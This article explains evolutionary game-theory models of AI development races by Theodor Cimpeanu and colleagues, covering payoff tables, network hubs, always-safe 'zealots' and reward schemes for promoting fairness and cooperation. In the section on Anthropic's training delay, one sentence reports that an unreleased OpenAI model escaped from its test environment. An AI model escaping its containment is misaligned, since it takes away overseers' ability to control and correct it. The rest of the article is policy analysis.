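# Theodor Cimpeanu's evolutionary game models of AI races and safety compliance

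## Who is Theodor Cimpeanu, and how does the AI race model work?

Theodor Cimpeanu is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Stirling who works with evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when agents copy those who earn more. Teesside University awarded him a doctorate on 1 October 2022 for his thesis, *Cost Effective Interventions in Complex Networks using Agent-Based Modelling and Simulations*. In it he studied how institutions with limited budgets can promote cooperation and fairness, with AI regulation as the last application. One of his three supervisors was The Anh Han, a computer scientist who has led much of the work on AI races. Cimpeanu was then a Research Fellow at the University of St Andrews, whose page *Dr Theodor Cimpeanu* lists publications from 2023. He was at Stirling by March 2025, according to the participants' list for Teesside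 University's *2025 AI Governance Modelling workshop*, and the University of Stirling's *Biological and Environmental Sciences staff directory* lists him among its research staff.

Cimpeanu's views on AI policy appear mainly in joint papers, so it is safer to attribute their conclusions to the group than to him. Some of these papers have many authors; *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) has eighteen. Most of this work builds on a model that Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts developed before Cimpeanu became involved. They presented it first in a preprint, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), and then in a 2020 journal article. Han received funding for research on the subject from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance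 in AI Race* (2023) records a grant of $224,747.

### How strategies spread by copying

In evolutionary game theory, each agent plays a strategy against others, receives a payoff, and occasionally looks at another agent and decides whether to switch strategies. Strategies with high payoffs spread through imitation, so agents don't need to work out the best move as rational players do in classical game theory.

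Han and colleagues model the switch with the Fermi rule, a formula from statistical physics. An agent A with payoff f_A copies an agent B with payoff f_B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β sets how much earnings matter. At β = 0, A has a 50% chance of copying B, whatever either earns. As β grows, A almost always copies a B who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less. With β = 0.1, the value in the original paper, A has a 73% chance of copying a B who earns 10 more.

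The population in that paper has 100 members and is well mixed, meaning that everyone interacts with everyone else. Very rarely an agent tries a new strategy at random. The newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next experiment, so the population spends nearly all its time with one strategy in use. What matters is which takeover is likelier. In a large population the answer reduces to a comparison of sums: strategy A is risk-dominant over B if

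(A's payoff against A) + (A's payoff against B) > (B's payoff against A) + (B's payoff against B).

A earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. As players copy each other, the population therefore tends to end up playing A, even if everyone would be better off if they all played B.

### The rules of the race

The AI race game is a repeated two-player game with seven parameters. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them. Safe developers (AS in the papers) always take precautions, and unsafe developers (AU) never do.

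| Symbol | Meaning | Early example | Late example |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | cost of precautions per round | 1 | 1 |
| s | speed of an unsafe developer, where a safe one has speed 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b | market benefit the two developers divide each round | 4 | 4 |
| B | prize for finishing first | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| W | rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| p_r | probability that disaster destroys the earnings of a developer that never takes precautions | 0.5 | 0.1 |
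| p_fo | probability per round that unsafe work comes to light | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Developers divide the market benefit in proportion to their speed. If unsafe work comes to light, that developer gets nothing from the market in that round and a rival whose record is clean takes the whole benefit. This gives four market payoffs:

- safe against safe: −c + b/2
- safe against unsafe: −c + (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b
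- unsafe against safe: (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1)
- unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p_fo²)b/2

The prize adds to these payoffs. Two safe developers finish together and split it, so each gets B/2W per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in W/s rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth sB/W per round. Two unsafe developers get sB/2W each per round. An unsafe developer's total is then multiplied by (1 − p_r), the chance that no disaster occurs. The amounts per round in the early example are as follows.

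| Developer and rival | Market | Prize | Payoff after disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 1.2 | 150 | 75.6 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 1.5 | 75 | 38.25 |

Two developers earn 51 each if both develop safely and 38.25 each if both develop unsafely. Copying each other still leads them to unsafe development, because unsafe developers earn more when the two strategies are mixed. In an evenly split population, a safe developer earns 26.4 on average and an unsafe one 56.9. At β = 0.1, a safe developer who compares payoffs with an unsafe one will switch about 95% of the time.

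### The early regime

A race is in the early regime when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit of a single round, b. The terms in b and c then hardly matter. The four payoffs, in the order of the table, become 1/2, 0, (1 − p_r)s and (1 − p_r)s/2 in units of B/W.

Safety is collectively better when 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s. Copying favours safety when 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5 the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, the only part of the early regime where they find that regulation raises welfare. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, developers drift to safety on their own. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and earns more, so forcing precautions on developers would lower their average earnings.

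The lower boundary depends on the modelling choice to count earnings per round. Over a whole race, two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but they risk losing it. They come out ahead at low risk only because they finish in 67 rounds, while safe developers need 100. If finishing a third sooner has little value in itself, the innovation zone should be much smaller.

Detection has almost no effect here because this kind of regulator can take away a round's sales but not the prize that developers are racing for. Even if every unsafe round were detected (p_fo = 1), the unsafe developer would lose all its market revenue but still have payoffs of 75 and 37.5, compared with 51 and 3 for the safe developer, so unsafe play would still spread.

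Han and colleagues also tried a third strategy, conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Such reciprocity often protects cooperation in long games, but in the early regime it leaves both boundaries unchanged because an unsafe rival still wins the prize. Adding more teams raises the upper boundary and eliminates the compliance zone, because a single unsafe team is enough to win.

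### The late regime, where the problem can reverse

In the late regime, the prize is so far off (B/W much smaller than b) that payoffs depend mainly on the earnings of each round. With the late values from the parameter table, the prize adds at most 0.015 per round. A safe developer earns 1.005 against another safe one and 2.04 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 0.88 against a safe one and 1.16 against another unsafe one.

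Two unsafe developers now do better than two safe ones, 1.16 to 1.005, yet safe play spreads because a safe developer's payoffs against the two kinds of rival sum to 3.05, and an unsafe developer's to 2.04. Most of the safe total is the 2.04 a safe developer earns against an unsafe rival, because it has the market to itself whenever the rival's conduct is discovered. At β = 0.1, each act of copying favours safety only slightly, by about 51 to 49, but the effect accumulates. In a population of 100, a lone safe developer is more than 150 times as likely to take over an unsafe population as a lone unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this zone should encourage risk-taking, and that less monitoring can raise welfare.

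The boundaries need some care. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a study of races on networks that reached its journal in 2022, reuse the game. Their text prints both late conditions for safety with a "less than" sign, while the caption of their figure places safety above the lines. The payoffs settle it in the caption's favour. Leaving out the prize, safety is collectively better when −c + b/2 > (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2, that is, when

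p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

At p_fo = 0.6 this is 0.22, so a risk of 0.1 falls on the side where unsafe development pays better. Copying favours safety when p_r exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the two safe market payoffs, added together, to the two unsafe ones. At p_fo = 0.6 that ratio is 3.04/2.24, the boundary is below zero, and safe play spreads at any level of risk. The expression Cimpeanu and colleagues print for this second boundary,

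(4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s)),

has no p_fo in it and is correct only when there is no detection at all. It then equals 0.64.

That special case shows how far the reversal depends on monitoring. Without detection, safety is collectively better above a risk of 0.5 but spreads only above 0.64. Between those values, developers face the familiar dilemma in which unsafe play spreads even though safety is collectively better. For these values of b, c and s, the two boundaries cross at a detection probability of about 0.18. Conditionally safe developers, however, can hold out against unsafe ones without detection at any risk above roughly 0.25, because in a race this long they lose one round to an unsafe rival and then match it.

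### Who bears the disaster

"Collectively better" here means better for the developers. If an unsafe developer causes a disaster, its payoff falls to zero but never below, so at worst it gains nothing from the race. Users, bystanders and the safe rival lose nothing.

Han and colleagues were aware of the first limit and tested a version in which race participants share the setback. The early boundaries did not move, probably because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns only 1.8 per round in the payoff table and so has little to lose in a disaster. In the late regime, sharing the setback enlarged the innovation zone and eliminated the dilemma zone. But this version still counts only the racers' lost earnings, so it leaves out the public and cannot represent a loss larger than the prize.

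To show how much this matters, the next table recalculates the early boundaries for s = 1.5 with a disaster that also does damage worth nine times an outright win. The first row is the published game; the other two are extensions of it.

| Who loses in a disaster | Safety collectively better above p_r of | Copying favours safety above p_r of |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe developer, its earnings only | 0.33 | 0.78 |
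| The same, and the public loses nine times an outright win | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| The same, and each developer loses nine times an outright win | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Harm to the public greatly widens the dilemma zone, because developers who do not suffer the harm keep copying each other as before. Harm to the developers lowers both boundaries, and copying starts to favour safety at a risk of 11%. The late reversal is even more fragile, and in the example above it disappears once a disaster harms outsiders about 1.2 times as much as it harms developers.

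So the published boundaries are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A p_r of 0.33 is a one-in-three chance that a developer forfeits its winnings, which might represent a failed product or a ruinous recall. The same chance of killing people would be intolerable, so the advice to encourage risk-taking does not apply to systems that could kill people. Copying other developers is also a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because until it does, the developers that seem worth copying are those that skipped precautions and avoided harm.

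### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The early example is a prisoner's dilemma in which unsafe play is defection. A player earns 75.6 by playing unsafe against a safe opponent, compared with 51 by playing safe, and 38.25 by playing unsafe against an unsafe opponent, compared with 1.8 by playing safe. Yet both players earn more when both are safe (51 each) than when both are unsafe (38.25 each). Many people describe the real AI race this way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth and mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

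Others think the label is wrong. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. In their view, states that put survival first should prefer joint restraint if they can rely on each other, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the technology. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

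The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted in 2026, has the simplest arithmetic. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it alone, that side wins unless it loses control of the system, in which case both sides suffer doom. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if the chance of doom is below win/(win + doom), where win is the size of the benefit and doom the size of the harm. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. A treaty then needs verification and assurance more than punishment. The argument depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, and a commenter under the post pointed out that winning might be as good as doom is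 bad, or better, which would put the threshold at 50% or higher.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which two states either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. (Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) In their model, loss of control harms both states, and the harm can exceed the value of winning. They find four possible situations, and the prisoner's dilemma is only part of one. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is fairly low (0.1 on their scale), then by their formulas racing is the only stable outcome when the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are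 both stable. Above 8.9 times, each state is better off pausing whatever the other does.

Han and colleagues' game contains the same transition, but at a far higher risk. Unsafe play stops being the best reply to a safe rival at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5, and above that the early game is a stag hunt. The threshold is so high because a developer loses only its winnings in a disaster. The critics are right that a large shared loss changes the game, but their conclusion leaves open which of the two stable outcomes a population reaches. In the copying model, unsafe play still spreads at p_r = 0.7, where the early game is already a stag hunt, because it is risk-dominant up to 0.78. The essay's payoffs behave similarly. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable at a 10% risk of doom but risk-dominant only at 18%.

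What people expect of their rivals therefore matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a short race in which unsafe moves were 1.5 times as fast and carried a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe play was no rarer at 90% than at 60%, although those values lie on opposite sides of the 0.78 boundary in the early regime. The experiment used a shorter race with different payoffs, so the boundary need not carry over exactly. In exploratory analyses, the rival's last move was the most consistent predictor. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after the other player had done so, and also when they were falling behind. Cimpeanu and colleagues' network study leaves out this response to rivals because it allows only strategies that never react to them.

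## Does it matter which developers compete with and copy each other?

In the original AI race model, every developer races against every other and may copy any of them. Real companies compete with only some of their rivals, and a few compete with far more than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore put the same game on networks, where linked developers race against each other and can copy each other. They found that when a few developers have very many links, safe development spreads in short races at levels of risk where the population in the original model ends up unsafe. They presented a three-page summary, *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development* (2022), at the artificial life conference ALIFE.

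### Four kinds of population

The study compares a well-mixed population of 100 agents with three kinds of network:

- **Square lattice:** 1,024 agents on a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join, so that everyone has exactly four neighbours.
- **Barabási-Albert network:** 1,000 agents with four links on average. The network grows one agent at a time, and each newcomer links to two existing agents, with a preference for those that already have many links.
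- **Dorogovtsev-Mendes-Samukhin network:** also 1,000 agents with four links on average, but each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to both of its ends. This creates many triangles, so an agent's rivals are often each other's rivals too. Network scientists call this clustering.

The last two are scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. In both, agents with a given number of links are about eight times as common as agents with twice that number.

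Each agent starts a run with a randomly assigned strategy, either always safe or always unsafe. Agents play against all their neighbours and add up the payoffs. A randomly chosen agent then compares its total with that of a random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that neighbour's strategy. For scale-free networks, every data point averages 250 runs, 25 on each of ten networks of the same kind.

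Two settings differ from the original model. Agents never try a strategy at random, so a strategy that dies out doesn't return. And β, which sets how strongly earnings influence copying, is 1 instead of 0.1. Total earnings in the early regime are in the hundreds, so agents almost always copy a neighbour who earns more and almost never copy one who earns less. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments to support this value, but β is measured per unit of payoff, so an estimate from a game with different stakes can't be applied directly.

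### Safer short races, but not always safer long ones

Arranging developers on a lattice made almost no difference. A few developers played safe when the risk was just below the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, the range of risk in which safe play is better for the group but unsafe play spreads. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four changed little.

In the early regime, safe play survived over a much wider range of risk on scale-free networks. Clustering strengthened this effect, most clearly at disaster probabilities of 0.5 and 0.65. The networks did not help at the low-risk end of the dilemma zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that developers would still need regulation.

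In the late regime, scale-free networks led to more unsafe play. This benefits developers when the risk is low, but in some cases unsafe play also persisted above the boundary where safety is collectively better. The main figure's caption attributes less unsafe play to scale-free networks in both regimes, which does not match the paper's description of the late regime.

### Why neighbours copy a safe hub

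The early-regime payoffs from the first section explain most of this. A safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival and 38.25 against an unsafe one. The totals for a hub with ten neighbours are as follows.

| Hub | Its ten neighbours | Hub's total | Hub's average per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | All safe | 510 | 51 |
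| Safe | Nine safe, one unsafe | 460.8 | 46.1 |
| Safe | All unsafe | 18 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | All safe | 756 | 75.6 |
| Unsafe | All unsafe | 382.5 | 38.25 |

Suppose one neighbour of a safe hub is unsafe and has no other rivals. It earns 75.6, more than any safe neighbour gets from the hub, but the hub's total is 460.8. When the two compare totals, the neighbour copies the hub and becomes safe. The same happens if the neighbour has up to six rivals in total, all safe. On a lattice, everyone has four links, so no one has the hub's advantage. A safe agent with one unsafe neighbour earns 154.8, while an unsafe agent with four safe neighbours earns 302.4, so unsafe play spreads.

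Unsafe hubs also attract imitators, but an unsafe hub's total payoff falls from 756 to 382.5 as its neighbours copy it, while a safe hub's rises from 18 to 510. If two such hubs, each with ten followers playing its strategy, also race against each other, the safe hub earns 511.8 and the unsafe hub 458.1. The unsafe hub then copies the safe one, and its followers later become safe too.

This works only if unsafe development is risky enough. With ten followers each, the safe hub earns more if the probability of disaster is above 0.44. With fifty followers each, the threshold falls to 0.36, close to the 0.33 at which safety becomes collectively better. This comparison is simplified, but it fits the simulations, in which networks helped at medium and high risk but failed at the lowest risks in the dilemma zone.

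Hubs can also preserve the worse strategy, which is probably why unsafe play sometimes survives on scale-free networks in long races. For example, safety is collectively better in the late regime with a disaster probability of 0.3. An unsafe hub with nine unsafe neighbours and one safe one earns about 8.8. The safe neighbour earns more per rival, but if it has only two rivals, both unsafe, it earns 4.1 in total and so copies the hub. In a well-mixed population, it would have as many rivals as everyone else, and safe play would spread.

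### Totals or averages?

The mechanism depends on agents comparing total payoffs. If they compare average payoffs per link instead, the safe hub with one unsafe neighbour scores 46.1 and the neighbour scores 75.6, so the hub copies the neighbour. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by dividing each agent's payoff by its number of links. The results were similar to those for well-mixed populations and lattices, but part of the late regime had more harmful unsafe play than either.

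The authors interpret the division as a cost of maintaining each link. Such costs are realistic, since a company that competes in ten markets needs staff and computing power for all ten. Managers and investors look at profit margins and returns on capital as well as total profit. Averaging is therefore a serious alternative to the main model, and it removes the main result.

Adding up payoffs is especially doubtful in the early regime, where the large prize is meant to represent a single decisive lead in AI. A hub with ten links runs ten separate races, each with its own prize of 10,000, but no developer can win a decisive lead ten times. The setup could instead describe a company with products in ten markets.

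### Hubs that are always safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested whether a few committed developers could change everyone else's behaviour. They replaced agents, in order from most to least connected, with zealots, who always develop safely whatever they earn. They defined a hub as any agent with at least a third as many links as the best-connected one.

In the early dilemma zone, at a disaster probability of 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs became zealots. Converting agents with a medium number of links added less, and the gains soon levelled off. When the researchers converted these agents first, there was no sharp rise. At a probability of 0.1, where unsafe development earns developers more, converting hubs reduced unsafe play only gradually. The researchers see this as an advantage for a regulator who does not know the true risk, because safe hubs help a lot when safety is needed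 without sacrificing much when it isn't. If disasters also harm the public, extra safety at the lower probability may not be a loss at all.

In the late regime, a single zealot in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, made the whole population safe in most runs. The payoffs suggest why. At a disaster probability of 0.1, a safe hub with ten unsafe neighbours earns 20.4, because it takes the market whenever their unsafe conduct is discovered. An unsafe neighbour with three other unsafe rivals earns about 4.4 and so copies the hub. In the early example, the same hub earns only 18 and the same neighbour earns 190, so at least four of the hub's ten neighbours must already be safe before that neighbour will copy it.

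Such influence is a problem when the hub follows the wrong strategy. At a disaster probability of 0.1, unsafe development is collectively better for developers in the late regime, but the lone zealot suppresses it. The paper suggests that conditional strategies, which respond to what a rival does, might prevent this, but it does not test them.

In the supplement to the article, they tested whether outside help makes zealots more effective. They made 10% of the high-degree agents zealots in an early race and gave them either a subsidy of 10 million, enough to ensure that any neighbour who compared payoffs would copy them, or extra speed worth 200, twice the prize per round. Both brought only slight improvements. The subsidy worked better at low risk and extra speed at high risk. One likely reason the gains were small is that the help makes a zealot's direct neighbours safe but doesn't raise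 those neighbours' own earnings, so they may still copy unsafe rivals further out.

### Should a regulator concentrate on a few central firms?

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by regulating only a minority of well-connected developers, provided that the industry resembles a scale-free network and others copy the firms that earn the most in total. Those few developers would still need quite strict regulation, since a zealot in the simulations never gives up precautions, even if it loses every race.

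The companies that build the most advanced AI may not form such a network. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the "four biggest AI labs". If four labs all compete with each other, each has three links, so none is a hub. They form a very small well-mixed population. The next table applies the early payoffs to it.

| Safe labs | Unsafe labs | Each safe lab earns | Each unsafe lab earns |
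|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.4 | 152.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 54.6 | 189.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 103.8 | 226.8 |

Even if three of the four labs are zealots, the fourth earns more than twice as much by skipping precautions, so it has no reason to copy them. It would earn less than they do only if the probability of disaster were above 0.77. Similarly, when Cimpeanu and colleagues checked the effect of making 10% of a well-mixed population zealots, the other 90% hardly changed. The model therefore supports rules that cover all the leading labs. Targeting hubs makes more sense for the many smaller developers who compete in particular markets and follow the example of a few large companies.

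The advantage of a safe hub depends on developers copying the same companies they compete with. The model uses one network for both, and the hub earns more when its imitators are also its rivals. If a start-up copies the safety practices of a large lab but competes with other start-ups, the lab gains nothing from being copied. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) studied this in cooperation games in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, which Cimpeanu and colleagues cite, and found that cooperation does best when the two networks overlap as much as possible. The AI study therefore uses the arrangement most favourable to its conclusion.

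The article also recommends increasing "heterogeneity or diversity" in the network to ease the race. It mentions two ways to do this, changing who is linked to whom or what information developers can see, but leaves both to later research. "Diversity" here means that some developers have far more links than others, not that companies or approaches are more varied, and in practice it could mean more concentration. That would conflict with the aims of competition policy and make the industry depend on how the central firms behave. In the early example, an unsafe hub with ten unsafe followers earns 382.5, so a small safe rival has no chance of converting it. The recommendation is weak without evidence that the largest firms will be the safe ones.

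### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Experiments with people give another reason for caution. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 people play the game on a lattice or a scale-free network. Models in which players copy successful neighbours predict more cooperation on the scale-free network, but the level was the same on both and similar to that in groups with no network structure. Participants did not respond to their neighbours' earnings. They were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round.

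If developers behave this way, a hub's high total gives it no special influence. A later experiment gave more support to the idea that networks can sustain cooperation. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found that people on fixed networks kept cooperating when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours. But everyone in a given network had the same number of neighbours, so the experiment provides no evidence that hubs are influential.

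Companies may pay more attention to a rival's profits than students do in a low-stakes game. Still, participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also responded to a rival's last move. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect conditional strategies to matter little in the early regime and more in the late one, but they base this on well-mixed populations.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic's delay?

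Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, acted a little like a safe hub in the model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off training its next AI model until at least January to work on safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If the zealot result applied, rivals should become more cautious too.

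Amodei (2026) expects something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety practices because those practices help Anthropic attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. As in the model, rivals copy a practice because it brings an advantage. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. The model leaves out this effect, since its safe hubs never make other developers go faster.

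However, Anthropic is not a zealot. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay is for at least six weeks, and that Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI also acted before Anthropic. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was therefore reacting to an incident and seeking an agreement, and developers in the network model can do neither.

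It is too early to know whether anyone will follow Anthropic. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports no new training delay by OpenAI or any other rival in response.

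## How can an institution change behaviour at the lowest cost?

A regulator, funder or investor can pay for the behaviour it wants instead of waiting for developers to copy a cautious rival. Its budget is limited and it sees only part of what goes on, so it must decide whom to reward, when and how much. Cimpeanu has studied this problem with Han and others in games about fairness and cooperation. One of these studies, Cimpeanu, Perret and Han's *Cost-efficient interventions for promoting fairness in the ultimatum game* (2021), is not about AI, but Teesside University's record links it to the Future of Life Institute's grant for research on AI races.

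In each study, before each round of copying, the outside body adds a reward to the payoffs of agents who qualify. It cannot order anyone to change. Its total cost is the reward multiplied by the number of payments, and the researchers look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of good behaviour.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Each player is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder. A strategy combines a high or low offer with a high or low standard for accepting one, so there are four strategies. In *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (2022, journal version 2023), Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues set the high offer at 60% of the sum and the low one at 10%. The average payoffs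 to the player in the left column are as follows.

| Player | Against fair, demanding | Against fair, undemanding | Against unfair, demanding | Against unfair, undemanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, demanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fair, undemanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unfair, demanding | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Unfair, undemanding | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Among players who make fair offers and reject unfair ones, an unfair player earns only 0.3 while the others earn 0.5. But a fair player who accepts any offer also earns 0.5, so that strategy can spread. Once it is common, unfair players earn 0.75. An institution that pays players for making fair offers, regardless of what they accept, therefore also pays those whose willingness to accept anything makes unfair offers profitable. In the simulations, this policy was on average the most expensive on scale-free networks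 with little clustering.

Defining a fair offer as 60% is odd, since the researchers cite evidence that people almost never offer more than half. They chose 60% because, without rewards, fair offers were close to their rarest at that value. They also checked their findings with fairness defined as an even split.

### Whom should the institution pay?

The studies compare three rules, which need different information:

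- The population rule pays every agent with the desired strategy while that strategy is rare enough in the whole population.
- The neighbourhood rule pays such an agent while the strategy is rare enough among its neighbours.
- The links rule pays such an agent if it is among the best connected.

The 2021 study modelled well-mixed populations and lattices. An institution had to be strict about whom it paid if it monitored only the population as a whole, and less so if it had local information. Paying only agents who were both fair and demanding was cheapest in almost all cases. Looser criteria helped only when agents often tried strategies at random.

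The later study used scale-free networks of 2,000 agents, with four links each on average. The next table gives the lowest total cost of reaching each standard, in thousands of payoff units.

| Network | Rule | 75% fair offers | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low clustering | Population | 169 | 176 | 294 |
| Low clustering | Neighbourhood | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Low clustering | Links | 67 | 143 | 513 |
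| High clustering | Population | 294 | 294 | 343 |
| High clustering | Neighbourhood | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| High clustering | Links | 25 | 158 | 1,261 |

Paying hubs is cheapest if the institution can tolerate a quarter of offers being unfair. With low clustering, it needs to reward only the ten best-connected agents. But these agents do not influence the edges of the network, so converting the last few unfair agents this way is very expensive. The neighbourhood rule does reach those last few. On both networks, its cheapest version paid responders who reject low offers, including some who made unfair offers themselves, because their refusals make low offers unprofitable.

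In the researchers' figures, clustering reduces the burden on investors mainly for the links rule at the lowest standard, though they state the benefit more generally. At the 99% standard, every rule costs more on the clustered network.

These costs also exclude what the institution would spend on gathering information. A neighbourhood rule requires it to know how each agent's neighbours behave, while a rule based on the number of links uses information that may be public. If local monitoring is expensive, the order in the table could change.

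### How extra spending fails

A bigger reward can cost less in total. For example, paying 1,000 agents 10 each per round for 100 rounds costs 1 million, while paying them 50 each costs 250,000 if the population changes within five rounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues found an expensive middle range in which rewards were large enough to produce change but too small to produce it quickly. Overspending was worst when the criteria for payment were loose, because much of the money went to agents who made little difference. The cheapest neighbourhood policy on the less clustered network used a reward of 56, although an ordinary agent with four links can earn at most 3 per round. The policy's total cost was equivalent to about 2,000 payments, or one per member of the population.

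Waiting until fair agents are rare avoids some unnecessary payments, but the institution then needs a larger reward to reverse the trend.

In a cooperation game, a badly chosen reward can leave the population worse off than no reward at all. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, used a simple prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks. Two cooperators get 1 each. A defector gets 1.8 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors get nothing. A simplified example shows how rewards can backfire:

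1. A defecting hub is linked to a cooperating hub that has ten cooperating neighbours. If all the defecting hub's other neighbours defect, it earns 1.8 and the cooperating hub earns 10. The defecting hub copies the cooperating one.
2. Now suppose an institution pays every cooperator 2, and this keeps six cooperators alive around the defecting hub. The defecting hub earns 7 × 1.8 = 12.6, while the cooperating hub earns 12 including its reward.
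3. The cooperating hub copies the defecting one, and its followers do the same.
4. The defectors run out of cooperators to exploit and their earnings collapse. Any surviving cooperators spread again, with the institution's help, and the cycle can restart.

In this example, a reward of 5 would raise the cooperating hub's payoff to 15 and prevent the reversal. The simulated networks have much larger hubs, and cycles occurred there even with rewards of 5. Scale-free networks already support a good deal of cooperation without rewards, so an institution can add less cooperation by intervening and risks disrupting more of it.

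Cimpeanu and colleagues first had agents copy their highest-earning neighbour, and the payments backfired mostly on networks with little clustering. When agents used the more random Fermi rule, the payments backfired on clustered networks too. With the Fermi rule, the neighbourhood rule achieved nearly full cooperation at the lowest cost, but it was also the most likely to reduce cooperation if the institution chose the wrong settings. The links rule avoided backfiring when agents copied their highest-earning neighbour, but it required large payments. Combining the neighbourhood and links rules and excluding the least-connected 5% also avoided backfiring, and cost less than either rule alone.

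Clustering made cooperation at least ten times cheaper to promote under the Fermi rule, a much clearer benefit than in the fairness game. So even within this group's work, the best policy depends on the game as well as the network. In an independent study, *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014), Chen and Perc found that giving well-connected agents larger rewards works best when cooperation brings a high return.

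### Adding artificial agents instead of paying people

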